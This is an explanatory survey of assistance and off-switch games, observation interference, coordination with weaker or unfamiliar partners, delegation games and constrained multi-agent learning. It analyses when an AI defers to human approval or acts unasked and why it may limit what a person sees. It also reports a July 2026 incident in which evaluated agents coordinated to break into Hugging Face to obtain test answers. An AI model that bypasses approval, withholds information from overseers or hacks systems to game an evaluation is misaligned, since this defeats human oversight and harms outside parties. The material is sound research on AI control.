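An assistance game models a person and the AI that assists her. Both receive a reward that depends on the person's preferences, so the AI gains by learning them. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) write in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that the model is appealing because nobody has to program the person to teach or the AI to learn, since both behaviours emerge in the best joint policy. Large assistance games are hard to solve, and Overman and Bayati describe AssistanceZero as the first approach that scales. Its assistant works in a version of Minecraft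 with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI is considering one action, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the AI off. If the AI is off, both receive a reward of 0.

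Suppose the AI thinks an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. Acting at once earns 2 on average. Waiting earns 6, because she allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −10. More generally, if the action is worth U, acting earns the average of U and waiting earns the average of max(U, 0), which is never below the average of U or below 0. An AI that is unsure of a fully informed, rational person's wishes therefore does best by waiting. If it is certain that the action is good, acting and waiting earn the same.

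The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, point out that the AI can't always trust her to be rational. If she picks the wrong option with probability e, waiting earns 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. The AI's own chance of being wrong if it acts is also 0.4, so with equal stakes on both sides it waits only if she errs less often than it would. An AI that was certain would never wait for a person who sometimes errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, with an imperfectly rational person, the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

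Waiting also has to reduce the reward by little or nothing. If asking reduces it by 1, the AI in the example still waits, because its expected reward is 5 for waiting and 2 for acting. But if it were 95% sure that the action was good, it would act, because its expected reward would be 9 for acting and 8.5 for waiting. The AI must also have no better way to learn what she knows. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own caveat that an AI with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

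### When each side knows something

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely.

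| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Each cell shows the shared payoff from running the code, and not running it has a payoff of 0. Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code merely fails on the new one.

If the AI always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, the average payoff from approving is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The pair earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

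Suppose the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code contributes (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2. When she gets a request, she refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and approves on version 2.0, which contributes 5/4. The total is 7/4. If both knew everything, they would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Checking her four possible rules shows that no other joint policy does as well. If she approves everything or refuses everything, the pair can get at most 1/2. If she approves only on version 1.0, they can get at most 3/4. If she approves only on version 2.0, they can get at most 7/4, and only if the AI runs legacy code at once and asks about modern code.

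Her rule is the same whether or not the AI always waits. It suits modern code, where the stakes are higher, but is wrong for legacy code on both versions. The AI therefore earns more by not asking her about legacy code, and she can then infer that any code it does ask about is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) contains a similar effect in a game where asking and overseeing both reduce the payoff. An AI that asks in only one situation reveals which situation it is in, but if it asks in both, the person has to apply the same correction to both.

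Always waiting is therefore not even a Nash equilibrium in the file deletion game, because if the person keeps her rule, the AI can raise the shared payoff from 1 to 7/4 by changing its own policy. Each side makes at most one decision, so independent learners that take small steps should still approach an equilibrium, but they won't stay at the joint policy in which the AI always asks.

They could also settle on something worse than the optimum. Suppose the AI runs all code without asking, and the person would approve anything if asked. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. It earns 1/2 and crashes her computer in a quarter of cases. Like the useless lamp at the crossing, it is fragile, because the AI would learn to ask about modern code if she became even slightly more likely to approve on version 2.0 than on version 1.0.

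### Who can have the whole decision

Garber and colleagues also prove when one side can hand the decision to the other without losing payoff. One side's observations are redundant if they add nothing to what the other side's observations reveal about the state. If the AI's observations are redundant, some optimal joint policy has the AI always wait. If the person's are redundant, some optimal joint policy has the AI never wait. These results hold even if neither side knows the whole state.

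In the original off-switch game, the AI's observations are redundant because the person already knows everything they reveal. The opposite case, where the person's observations are redundant, requires more than giving the AI better sensors. The state includes her preferences, so the AI must also know whatever she knows about what she wants.

Communication can make one side's observations redundant. In the file deletion game, the AI could tell the person which kind of code it has and let her decide, or she could tell the AI which version she has and let it decide. Both arrangements earn 2, so the shared reward gives no reason to prefer either, although the second leaves her no say in the decision.

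A limited channel can make the AI wait less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI makes one of three observations, two of them rare, and the person makes one of four. If the AI cannot send messages, the best joint policy has it always wait and earns 7.5. If it can choose between two messages, the pair can earn 9.75 when the AI uses them to tell the rare observations apart and acts at once on the common one. With three messages it can report everything it sees, and always waiting is optimal again. (With the payoffs they print, the pair can also earn 9.75 if the AI always waits and uses one message for two observations. A slightly higher payoff in one cell would break the tie.)

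### Better information and less waiting

Free information never lowers a single decision-maker's best achievable payoff, because she can ignore it. Garber and colleagues show that the same holds for an AI and the person it assists. If one side's observations become more precise, the two can still achieve the same payoff, because that side can simulate the lost noise and act as it did before.

A better-informed person does not always get more say, as a second version of the file deletion game shows. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely. The AI sees the code type.

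| | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the person can see only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. Running the code on a version that starts with 1 loses on average, so she approves only on version 2.0. The AI does best by always waiting, and the pair earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full version number, she refuses on version 1.0, where type B would lose 5, and approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0. This rule is perfect for type B, but for type A it earns −2 + 3 = 1 across the three versions, compared with 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 if the AI runs the code without asking. So the AI now runs type A at once and asks only about type B. The pair earns (2 + 6)/6 = 4/3 on average, and the AI waits half as often as before.

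Her better information is worth 1/6 on its own, because the pair would earn (1 + 6)/6 = 7/6 even if the AI still asked every time. The AI's decision to stop asking about type A adds another 1/6.

Giving the AI less precise information can backfire in the same way. In another of their examples, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code and sees whether there are few, some or many. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. The AI does best to ask when there are few or some bugs and act at once when there are many, for a payoff of 11/6. If it cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it does best to act at once in both cases. It then asks less often, and the payoff falls to 5/3.

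These examples prove that such reversals are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often games like these arise in practice. They also assume free feedback, a single round and a rational person.

### A person who ignores what waiting reveals

A rational person in these games considers what the AI would have done in other cases, but real people may not. Finding the best joint policy is also NP-hard, as in other one-round team problems. So Garber and colleagues model a simpler person, who approves an action whenever it looks good on average given only what she sees.

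In both versions of the file deletion game, she makes the same choices as the fully rational person. The AI therefore still runs some code without asking, and it has reason to do so even if she infers nothing from its requests.

But more information can now make the pair worse off. In the next table, the AI sees the column, and the six cells are equally likely.

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
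| **Row 1** | 1 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 2 | −3 |
| **Row 3** | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell only whether the case is in row 3, she approves in rows 1 and 2, because their payoffs average 1/4. The AI waits in column A and switches itself off in column B, and the pair earns (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If she sees the exact row, she refuses in row 2, where the payoffs average −1/2. The pair loses the payoff of 2, and the AI does best by waiting every time, which earns 1/3. A person who knew the AI's policy would realise that it waits only in column A and would approve in row 2, so the pair would still earn 1/2.

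In this case the AI defers more often and the person has more information, yet her own payoff is lower. An AI that could choose what she sees would do better by showing her less.

### Limiting what the person sees

Emmons and colleagues study this incentive by asking whether an AI that fully shares a person's goals would ever interfere with her observations. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given her more information.

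In one example, a person wants to install software that comes in ten versions. She can see a list of the available versions but not which will work with her other software. The AI knows which will work. It cannot tell her, but it can remove versions from the list. Under the best joint policy, it removes the ones that won't work. If six versions are available and two work, she picks a working one a third of the time from the full list and every time from the shortened list.

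This result depends on the AI having private information and no other way to share it. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI has no private information, or can send the person unlimited messages without lowering the shared reward, some optimal joint policy involves no interfering actions. They doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people and AI systems may misunderstand each other.

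Whether shortening the list counts as interference also depends on whether she knows the AI's policy. If she doesn't, the shortened list contains strictly less information than the full one, but if she does, she can learn from it which versions work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference is judged in this way, by the AI's whole policy, an optimal joint policy never needs it. They avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the policy can still have accurate beliefs, though less certain ones.

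The guarantee fails for a person who doesn't play her best response. The AI may then limit what she sees to learn her preferences from her choices, or to spare her a confusing decision. In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues let the AI hide products from a person who chose with some randomness. When the AI had no private information, every additional hidden product lowered the average reward. The number of hidden products that gave the highest average reward grew with the AI's private information, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also kept the person from using what she knew about it.

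### How much two parties must exchange

Open communication removes most of these incentives, so it matters how much the two sides would have to tell each other. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) bounds a related quantity. In its setting, several parties, who may be people or AI systems, each hold private information and want to agree on the expected value of M objectives. They succeed if their estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

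For two parties, the general bound is that some problems require them to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M log(1/ε)

whatever method they use and however much computing power they have. Halving ε adds only a fixed number of bits per objective, so precision is cheap. The number of objectives matters more. A thousand objectives need a thousand times as many bits as one.

The cost can be much higher if the parties start with different beliefs. Let D be the number of possible states for each objective, and let ν, between 0 and 1, measure how far apart the initial beliefs are. For a broad class of methods, in which the parties first build a common set of starting beliefs and no single bit changes them too abruptly, the bound for two parties is proportional to

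M(Dν + log(1/ε))

With a million states, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 100,000 and the second is about 7, so nearly all the communication is used to reconcile the initial beliefs.

Nayebi also proves that two rational parties with unlimited computing power will agree after a number of messages that grows at most in proportion to MD + M³/(ε²δ²). For parties with limited computing power, his upper bound on the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of states. For one family of random-sampling methods, he constructs cases where exponential computation is unavoidable, because the parties disagree about an event too rare to turn up in a reasonable sample. He describes his conclusion as "cautious optimism" and recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

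The lower bounds describe the hardest problems, and many problems are much easier. In the file deletion game, one bit from the AI is enough. But agreement doesn't guarantee a good decision. Garber and colleagues use a game where the person sees one digit and the AI sees another, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. An action earns 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match. Before they say anything, both estimate that the action is worth 0.5, so they already agree. If they act on that estimate, they earn 0.5 on average. If either reveals its digit, they can skip the action when the digits match, which raises the average to 1.

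### Is an optimal assistant unsafe?

None of these assistants works against the person. Her own payoff is 7/4 with an AI that runs legacy code without asking and 1 with an AI that always asks. Emmons and colleagues also stress that every form of interference they study is for the person's benefit. If the payoffs are right, a person who understood the game would choose the same policy for her AI, and overriding it would make her worse off. Someone who calls that policy unsafe has to value her control for its own sake or doubt the model.

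Suppose an operator values control enough to forbid the AI from ever running code without approval. The policy that is optimal without this rule breaks it on half of all requests. Under the rule, the AI's best policy is to drop legacy code and ask about modern code, which gives an average reward of 5/4. The rule therefore lowers the reward by 7/4 − 5/4 = 1/2 per request. It is worthwhile only if the lack of approval makes each run worse for her by more than 1, which is also the loss from a failed run. Not everyone would object that strongly.

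Doubts about the model can justify the same rule. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in their game may capture only what the person acts to maximise, not everything she cares about. In the file deletion game, the AI runs legacy code because it puts the loss from failure at 1. The gain when the code works is only 3, so if the true loss is above 3, running it unasked does worse than dropping it.

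Whatever the operator's reason for the rule, training the AI on the unchanged shared reward won't produce it. An AI that started out always asking would learn to stop asking about legacy code, because asking less raises the shared reward. The operator has to add a penalty for unapproved runs or take away the AI's ability to make them.

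## When a weaker partner cannot follow the better strategy

In the file deletion game, the person could always do her part, because approving or refusing a request takes no skill. A warehouse robot may know exactly what its partner is trying to do and still be unable to do its share. Suppose, as an invented example, that the upgrade lets robot A hand over a shelf without stopping. If both robots stop for the hand-over, the team earns 10. If they do it on the move, the team earns 14 when B carries out its part and −30 when B drops the shelf. If B succeeds with probability p, the moving hand-over earns

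14p − 30(1 − p) = 44p − 30

on average, which is more than 10 only if p is above 90.9%.

| B's success rate | Stopping | Handing over on the move |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 14 |
| 95% | 10 | 11.8 |
| 80% | 10 | 5.2 |
| 60% | 10 | −3.6 |

Designers often train an agent by self-play, with copies of itself as partners. A copy of A can do everything A can, so the moving hand-over always succeeds in training and A learns to use it. The two copies reach the team optimum for a game that doesn't include B. When A is then paired with a partner that succeeds 80% of the time, it earns an average of 5.2 per hand-over, but it could earn 10 by stopping.

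If A trains with the real B, it learns to stop, because that is its best response to B's success rate. But this doesn't remove the danger either. If B succeeded 95% of the time, the moving hand-over would be the better choice, and a correctly trained pair would drop 50 shelves per thousand hand-overs, even if that exceeded the operator's limit on accidents.

Measuring B's ability also causes accidents. If B's success rate is around 93%, A needs about 625 attempts to estimate it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and a shelf will fall in about 44 of them.

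B may improve with practice, but it gets practice only when A attempts the moving hand-over. Suppose B starts at an 80% success rate and gains one percentage point for every 100 attempts. It passes 90.9% after about 1,090 attempts. By then the pair has dropped about 160 shelves and earned about 2,600 less reward than it would have by stopping every time. If A responds to B's current success rate, it switches to stopping every time long before that, even if more practice would eventually increase the total reward.

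### Chess with a weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in chess, where the best programs play far better than any person. The strong player is Leela, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. The paper estimates its rating at about 3050, above the best human players. The weak player is Maia, which imitates people from records of their games. The paper mostly uses the version based on players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile.

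"Designing Skill-Compatible AI: Methodologies and Frameworks in Chess" uses two team games in which each side has one strong and one weak player, who share a reward because they win or lose together. In hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses a move with it. In the tag-team game, a coin flip before every move decides which teammate makes it, and the two can't consult. A strong move by Leela, the stronger engine, may need one exact follow-up, and if the coin then picks Maia, the weaker one, Maia probably won't find it.

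Hamade and colleagues built three agents to replace Leela as the strong partner. One of them, the tree agent, searches ahead as Leela does, but it uses Maia's predictions of which moves come next and who will win, so it makes plans that Maia might continue. It needs no strong engine and no further training.

The expector agent looks only two moves ahead. In the tag-team game, it considers the five most promising moves, works through the four possible results of the next two coin flips, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece. The agent needs a model of the other players and a strong engine to judge positions.

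Only the attuned agent involves training. Hamade and colleagues generated 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia and used them to adjust Leela's neural network, which learns from them how positions turn out when Maia makes some of the moves.

Each agent then teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and an identical Maia. The table gives win shares, counting a draw as half a win, so 50% means the sides are equal.

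| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | about 56% | 4.5% to 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela's team but lose heavily to Leela in ordinary chess. A team of two Maias loses badly (last row), so resembling the weak partner isn't enough.

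The gain came from the partner's moves. In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves reduced its team's chance of winning by slightly more than Leela's did, an average of 1.37 percentage points per move compared with 1.16. But the expector's partner lost less per move than Leela's partner, 3.37 points compared with 4.21.

Part of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing team's weak member, which has no equivalent in a warehouse. A version of the expector that looked only for traps scored 62.5%, and one that tried only to help its own partner scored 57%. The 57% figure is the better guide for a team without opponents.

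The agents also depend on an accurate model of their partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the 1100-rated Maia with a 1900-rated one, the tree agent fell to 41.5% in the tag-team game and the attuned agent to 37.5% in hand and brain. Agents designed for the 1900-rated Maia scored between 51% and 57% with the weaker one. Underestimating the partner therefore did more damage here, whereas overestimating B is the worse mistake in the hand-over example. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents designed for weak players gamble on traps that better players avoid.

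Matching the partner's strength was not enough. The expector's share dropped from 66.5% to 44% when its partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine set to play at Maia's level but in a very different style. Using the Maia nearest to each person's rating, the expector did better with imitations of 23 individual people. Its median share was 53.3%, and it did clearly better than Leela with 18 of the 23.

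No people took part in these experiments. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) has since studied how people switch between the two roles when they play hand and brain with an AI partner. Models of human players have also improved. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie on records of human games to imitate people's moves, how long they think and when they resign. Against players rated from 1000 to 2600, its level was on average within 49 rating points of its opponent's.

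*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) tests another arrangement, in which Maia and Leela each suggest a move and a manager chooses between them if they disagree. The team combined a 1900-rated Maia with a Leela of about equal strength. On their own against Stockfish, Maia scored 0.40 and Leela scored 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored 0.48. Letting the manager search much deeper raised the team's score only to 0.50, although the same engine would have scored 0.94 by choosing every move itself.

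A manager that had learned only from the results of games, without seeing the suggested moves, reached 0.54. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert suffers from a "curse of knowledge", because it judges each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself. Self-play leads robot A to make the same error. But knowing the partners did not help when they were very unequal, since in the two most lopsided teams neither kind of manager did better than Leela alone.

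*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes AI help that improves a person's play from a team that outperforms each of its members, which is harder to achieve. The tag-team experiments don't show a team outperforming both members, because Maia had to make about half the moves and Leela would surely have done better making them all. They show how a strong player can reduce the disadvantage of having a weak partner.

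### Partners with different conventions

A partner can also be highly skilled and still misread what an agent is doing. Researchers have studied this mainly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They build stacks of cards by colour and number, and can use a limited supply of hints to name a colour or number in a partner's hand. A perfect score is 25, and the third misplayed card ends the game, usually with a score of zero.

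By 2019, self-play had nearly solved the card game Hanabi for identical partners, with a method called SPARTA averaging 24.61 out of 25 points. But agents that learn together tend to develop private codes. A hint about red might come to mean "discard your oldest card", which helps only a partner that learned the same code. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play agents fail with people in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver dishes together.

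Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, tested several training methods by pairing the resulting agents with stand-ins for human Hanabi players. They built the stand-ins by training programs to imitate the moves in 101,096 recorded two-player games, then improving them through self-play with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The stand-ins average 22.76 points when paired with copies of themselves. The table shows how other agents scored with them over 1,000 games each.

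| Method | Partner assumed in training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | A partner whose past moves came from a fixed, simpler policy | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to imitation | A program that imitates people | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | Many self-play agents, at different stages of training | 14.01 | 16 |
| Self-play | A copy of itself | 10.16 | 14 |

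Off-Belief Learning did best without using any human games. At its first level, an agent reads its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns almost nothing from a hint beyond the literal content, and the agents cannot develop a private code. At each later level, the agent assumes that past moves came from an agent one level below.

The self-play agent's exact score is not very reliable because it comes from a single training run. Its mean is well below its median, which suggests that some games failed completely while the rest went reasonably well. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, failed more often. Given a description of human conventions but no training in Hanabi, it averaged 9.91 over 100 games, with a median of zero. Newer models may do better.

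Human players add their own risks because they bring their habits to every partner. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compares how often played cards fail with how often they would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. For example, if the literal hints and visible cards imply a 40% chance of failure, but such cards fail 15% of the time, the gap is 25 percentage points. The gap was 26.2 points in games between people, 16.4 for people playing with an AI, and −0.6 for pairs of simple rule-based programs.

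The games paired people at random with one of three AI programs. Based on the hints' literal meaning, the cards people played had about the same risk of failing with all three, between 38% and 41%. They actually failed 14.4% of the time with one of the programs that choose hints according to what the person should do next, and 34.4% of the time with a program that doesn't. People took about the same risks even with a partner whose hints did not justify them. Two enthusiasts made over half of the plays, but Fukushima and colleagues also found the difference when they compared the same person's games with different programs. A gap between the literal risk and the actual failure rate doesn't prove that players share a convention, since a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces one.

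Off-Belief Learning shows the same trade-off as the moving hand-over. Judged only by the hints' literal meaning, the cards its agents played had a 7.8% chance of failing at the first level and 24.1% at the highest. From the gaps that Fukushima and colleagues report, the actual failure rates work out at about 6% and 2%. The more advanced agents do better because their partners' hints carry extra meaning. With a partner whose hints had only their literal meaning, equally risky cards would fail about 24% of the time.

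Methods that adapt to their partner during play have made progress with people. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an agent learns a set of skills for the cooking game Overcooked and switches between them based on what its partner is doing. With human partners, it earned 22% to 47% more joint reward than an earlier method, depending on the kitchen. The reward counts dishes served, so it would not show whether the people had to keep out of the agent's way.

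### Partners that adapt in return

Adapting to a partner becomes harder when the partner is also adapting. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning rule is guaranteed to cooperate with every such partner.

The first example is a partner that stops cooperating for good after one mismatch. A and B each earn 2 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 if they choose different ones, but B also has a safe action that always earns 1. One type of B plays action 1 until A plays action 2, then plays safe forever. Another type plays action 2 until A plays action 1, then plays safe forever. A could earn 2 per round with either type if it knew which one it faced, but it finds out only after its first choice, which may already have made B play safe forever. The best A can guarantee is an average of 1.5,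 by picking its first action at random.

One might hope that a forgiving partner would solve this. So Loftin and Oliehoek consider partners with whom A's mistakes do no lasting damage. If A commits to any fixed action, its average reward in the long run is the same whatever happened before. They use a game in which A and B each have N actions and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For any learning rule that A might use, they construct a forgiving partner with whom A falls short of the best fixed action by at least

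½((N − 2)/N − δ)²

per round on average, where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions this comes to about 0.32, and with many actions it approaches one half.

The construction depends on whether A ever settles on an action. If A settles, B plays at random until A has almost certainly done so, and from then on matches only the action that A was least likely to have settled on. If A never settles, B predicts how long A will stay with each action and begins to match it only after A has probably moved on. A therefore sees almost nothing but random play, although it would have earned 1 per round by sticking with any action. A learning rule that sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't will fail in one of these two ways.

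This doesn't contradict the convergence theorems, because they specify how every agent learns, while here B can do anything. B is built with full knowledge of A's learning rule and gives up reward to defeat it, which a partner pursuing the shared reward would not do. For learning rules that sometimes settle, B's strategy may be impossible to compute. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable rule could succeed with every computable forgiving partner. They suggest assuming instead that B adapts only in ways that make sense given its beliefs about A.

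Even a sensible partner can be slow to change. Suppose B plays the best response to the average of A's past actions, a rule known as fictitious play. If A has chosen action 1 for 1,000 rounds and then switches to action 2, B keeps playing action 1 for about another 1,000 rounds. An upgraded A that tried action 2 for only 500 rounds would earn 0 throughout and might conclude that the action was useless, although continuing would eventually have earned it 2 per round.

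### Why alignment and capability are both needed

A shared reward gives the robots the same goal, but the examples so far show that much still depends on what they can do together. Sourbut and colleagues make this precise in delegation games, where several people each have an agent acting for them. They measure how well each agent's preferences match its own person's and how capable each agent is. They also measure two properties of the group. Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another, and collective capability is how far the agents get beyond the worst outcome that their individual abilities allow.

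They prove that failing on one count can undo success on the others. Even if every agent is perfectly capable and wants exactly what its person wants, the game's only equilibrium may leave the people with almost none of what they could have had. The same can happen when the agents' preferences are almost identical. Capability alone is not enough either, because a capable agent with the wrong preferences gets what it wants and leaves its person worse off.

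Their main theorem limits how far the people's average payoff can fall below the best possible:

shortfall ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

Here n is the number of people, IAᵢ is the alignment between person i and her agent, m̂ᵢ is the strength of her preferences and K is a constant. In the square brackets, w* is the agents' best possible average payoff, w₀ is their payoff in the worst equilibrium and w_ε is the worst payoff consistent with their individual capabilities. CC is the agents' collective capability, r converts their payoffs into the people's, and R accounts for agents weighing people's interests unequally.

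With one reward that all the agents receive, and that matches what everyone wants, r is 1 and the terms for misalignment vanish. This leaves

shortfall ≤ (w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)

We can apply this to the hand-over, where the best outcome is 14 and the worst equilibrium, in which A always stops, earns 10. This is an equilibrium because B loses nothing by being bad at moving hand-overs if A always stops, and A does best to stop if B is bad at them. If A instead uses the moving hand-over with a partner that succeeds 80% of the time, the pair averages 5.2. B's capability is 0.8, since it gets 80% of the way from −30 to 14. A is the better robot, but its capability is 0 because it has chosen the worse of its two options with this partner. The worst payoff that these capabilities allow is 5.2, so the collective capability is also 0, and the limit is (10 − 5.2) + (14 − 10) = 8.8, which equals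 the pair's shortfall from the best outcome. Of this, 4.8 comes from A's failure to adjust to B, and 4 from the gap between stopping and a moving hand-over that always works.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that, however slight the agents' imperfections, there is a game in which every equilibrium is ideal for everyone, yet agents with those imperfections can end up close to the worst outcome. Many games are more robust, but errors add up quickly when a plan needs every agent to do its part. If a hundred robots each act correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, they all succeed only 37% of the time.

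In simulations with small random games, the people's average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating when there are only about ten outcomes. When they tried to estimate the measures from limited observations, capability was much harder to estimate than alignment. Judging how well agents are doing requires knowing what else they could have achieved, and capable agents may never produce the worse outcomes needed for comparison. The estimation method therefore requires observing the agents alone as well as together. A record of A working smoothly with its own copy doesn't show how A and B each act alone or how they act together.

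## Harms that the shared reward does not count

Even if A and B are equally able, have trained together and have reached the team optimum, they can keep causing harm that the reward leaves out. This differs from the pallet game, where the reward counted the accident but the robots failed to prevent it.

Suppose the usual route earns a reward of 10 per delivery and causes 0.5 near-misses per thousand deliveries, within the operator's limit of 1. The upgrade makes A agile enough to cut through the pickers' walkway, which earns 12 and causes 8 near-misses per thousand. The robots converge on the walkway, and the operator could not have foreseen this harm from any convergence theorem, because the theorems concern only V.

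Greater ability makes an agent more likely to cause such harm if harmful strategies earn more reward, but not if harm is unrelated to reward. Suppose 2% of all possible strategies are harmful, and each of these earns more than any harmless one because it skips a precaution. An agent that can carry out ten strategies, drawn at random, has an 18% chance of having a harmful one. For an agent with a hundred strategies, the chance is 87%. Either agent will use a harmful strategy if it has one. If harm is instead unrelated to reward, each agent's best strategy has a 2% chance of being harmful.

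*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) reports simulations in which unsafe behavior generally brought more reward. Several agents each control some of a robot's joints, and they receive more reward the faster the robot moves, while separate rules cap its speed or require it to stay upright. Agents trained with two standard algorithms that ignore the rules broke them heavily in all six settings, and generally received more reward than agents trained with methods that tried to follow them. The simulations deliberately put speed in conflict with safety, so they show how the problem arises but not how common it is.

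### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, many agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks harmed an outsider while pursuing a test result. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated through an improvised message board. They used one another's exploits, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. According to Anderson, they were trying to get the answers to the evaluation. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models with weakened refusals on cyber tasks.

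Anderson mentions no shared reward. The only training described publicly is subagent training, which prepares agents to work for an orchestrating agent. OpenAI believes this training made the agents more inclined to defer to other agents. The incident isn't a test of the theorems because there is no evidence that the agents shared a reward or that their learning had converged.

### A junction that only one robot may cross

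The formal remedy, called constrained learning, is to measure the harm H(π) separately and limit it. The agents maximise V(π) only among joint policies for which H(π) is no higher than a chosen limit. The limit can rule out unsafe joint policies, but it can also trap a team in a poor one.

Suppose two robots, A and B, approach a junction that only one may cross at a time. The team earns 3 when A crosses and 1 when B crosses, and the reward doesn't count collisions.

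| | B crosses | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A crosses** | 4, with a collision | 3 |
| **A waits** | 1 | 0 |

Without a limit on collisions, each robot gains by crossing whatever the other does, so they converge on colliding every time. If the operator rules out collisions, the best joint policy is for A to cross and B to wait, which earns 3. But the robots may instead have learned that B crosses and A waits, which earns 1. Neither robot can then improve the reward alone without breaking the limit, because A would add 3 by crossing but cause a collision, and B would lower the reward to 0 by waiting.

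Both of these safe outcomes are generalised Nash equilibria. A joint policy π* is a generalised Nash equilibrium if it meets the limit and

V(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ V(π*)

for every agent i and every policy πᵢ that would keep the team within the limit. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, an agent may consider any of its policies. Here, the policies open to A depend on what B does.

The order of updates can decide which equilibrium the robots reach. If both start by waiting and they take turns updating, the robot that updates first learns to cross, and the other keeps waiting because it can no longer cross safely.

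A looser limit creates many more equilibria. Let p and q be the probabilities with which A and B cross, so the reward is 3p + q and they collide with probability pq. If the operator allows collisions in 1% of encounters, every pair of probabilities with pq = 0.01 is a generalised Nash equilibrium. The reward is 3.01 at p = 1 and q = 0.01, and 1.03 at p = 0.01 and q = 1. At p = q = 0.1 it is only 0.4, yet neither robot may cross more often unless the other crosses less.

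The operator could instead subtract a penalty λ from the reward for each collision. If λ is 2, A gains 3 − 2 = 1 by crossing even when B also crosses. B then does better by waiting, so the robots learn to reach a reward of 3. But if they learn in small steps from the point where only B crosses, B doesn't begin to yield until A crosses more than half the time, so they collide often before then. If λ is above 3, A loses reward by crossing when B does, and the pair can stay at a reward of 1.

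### When no penalty gives the right answer

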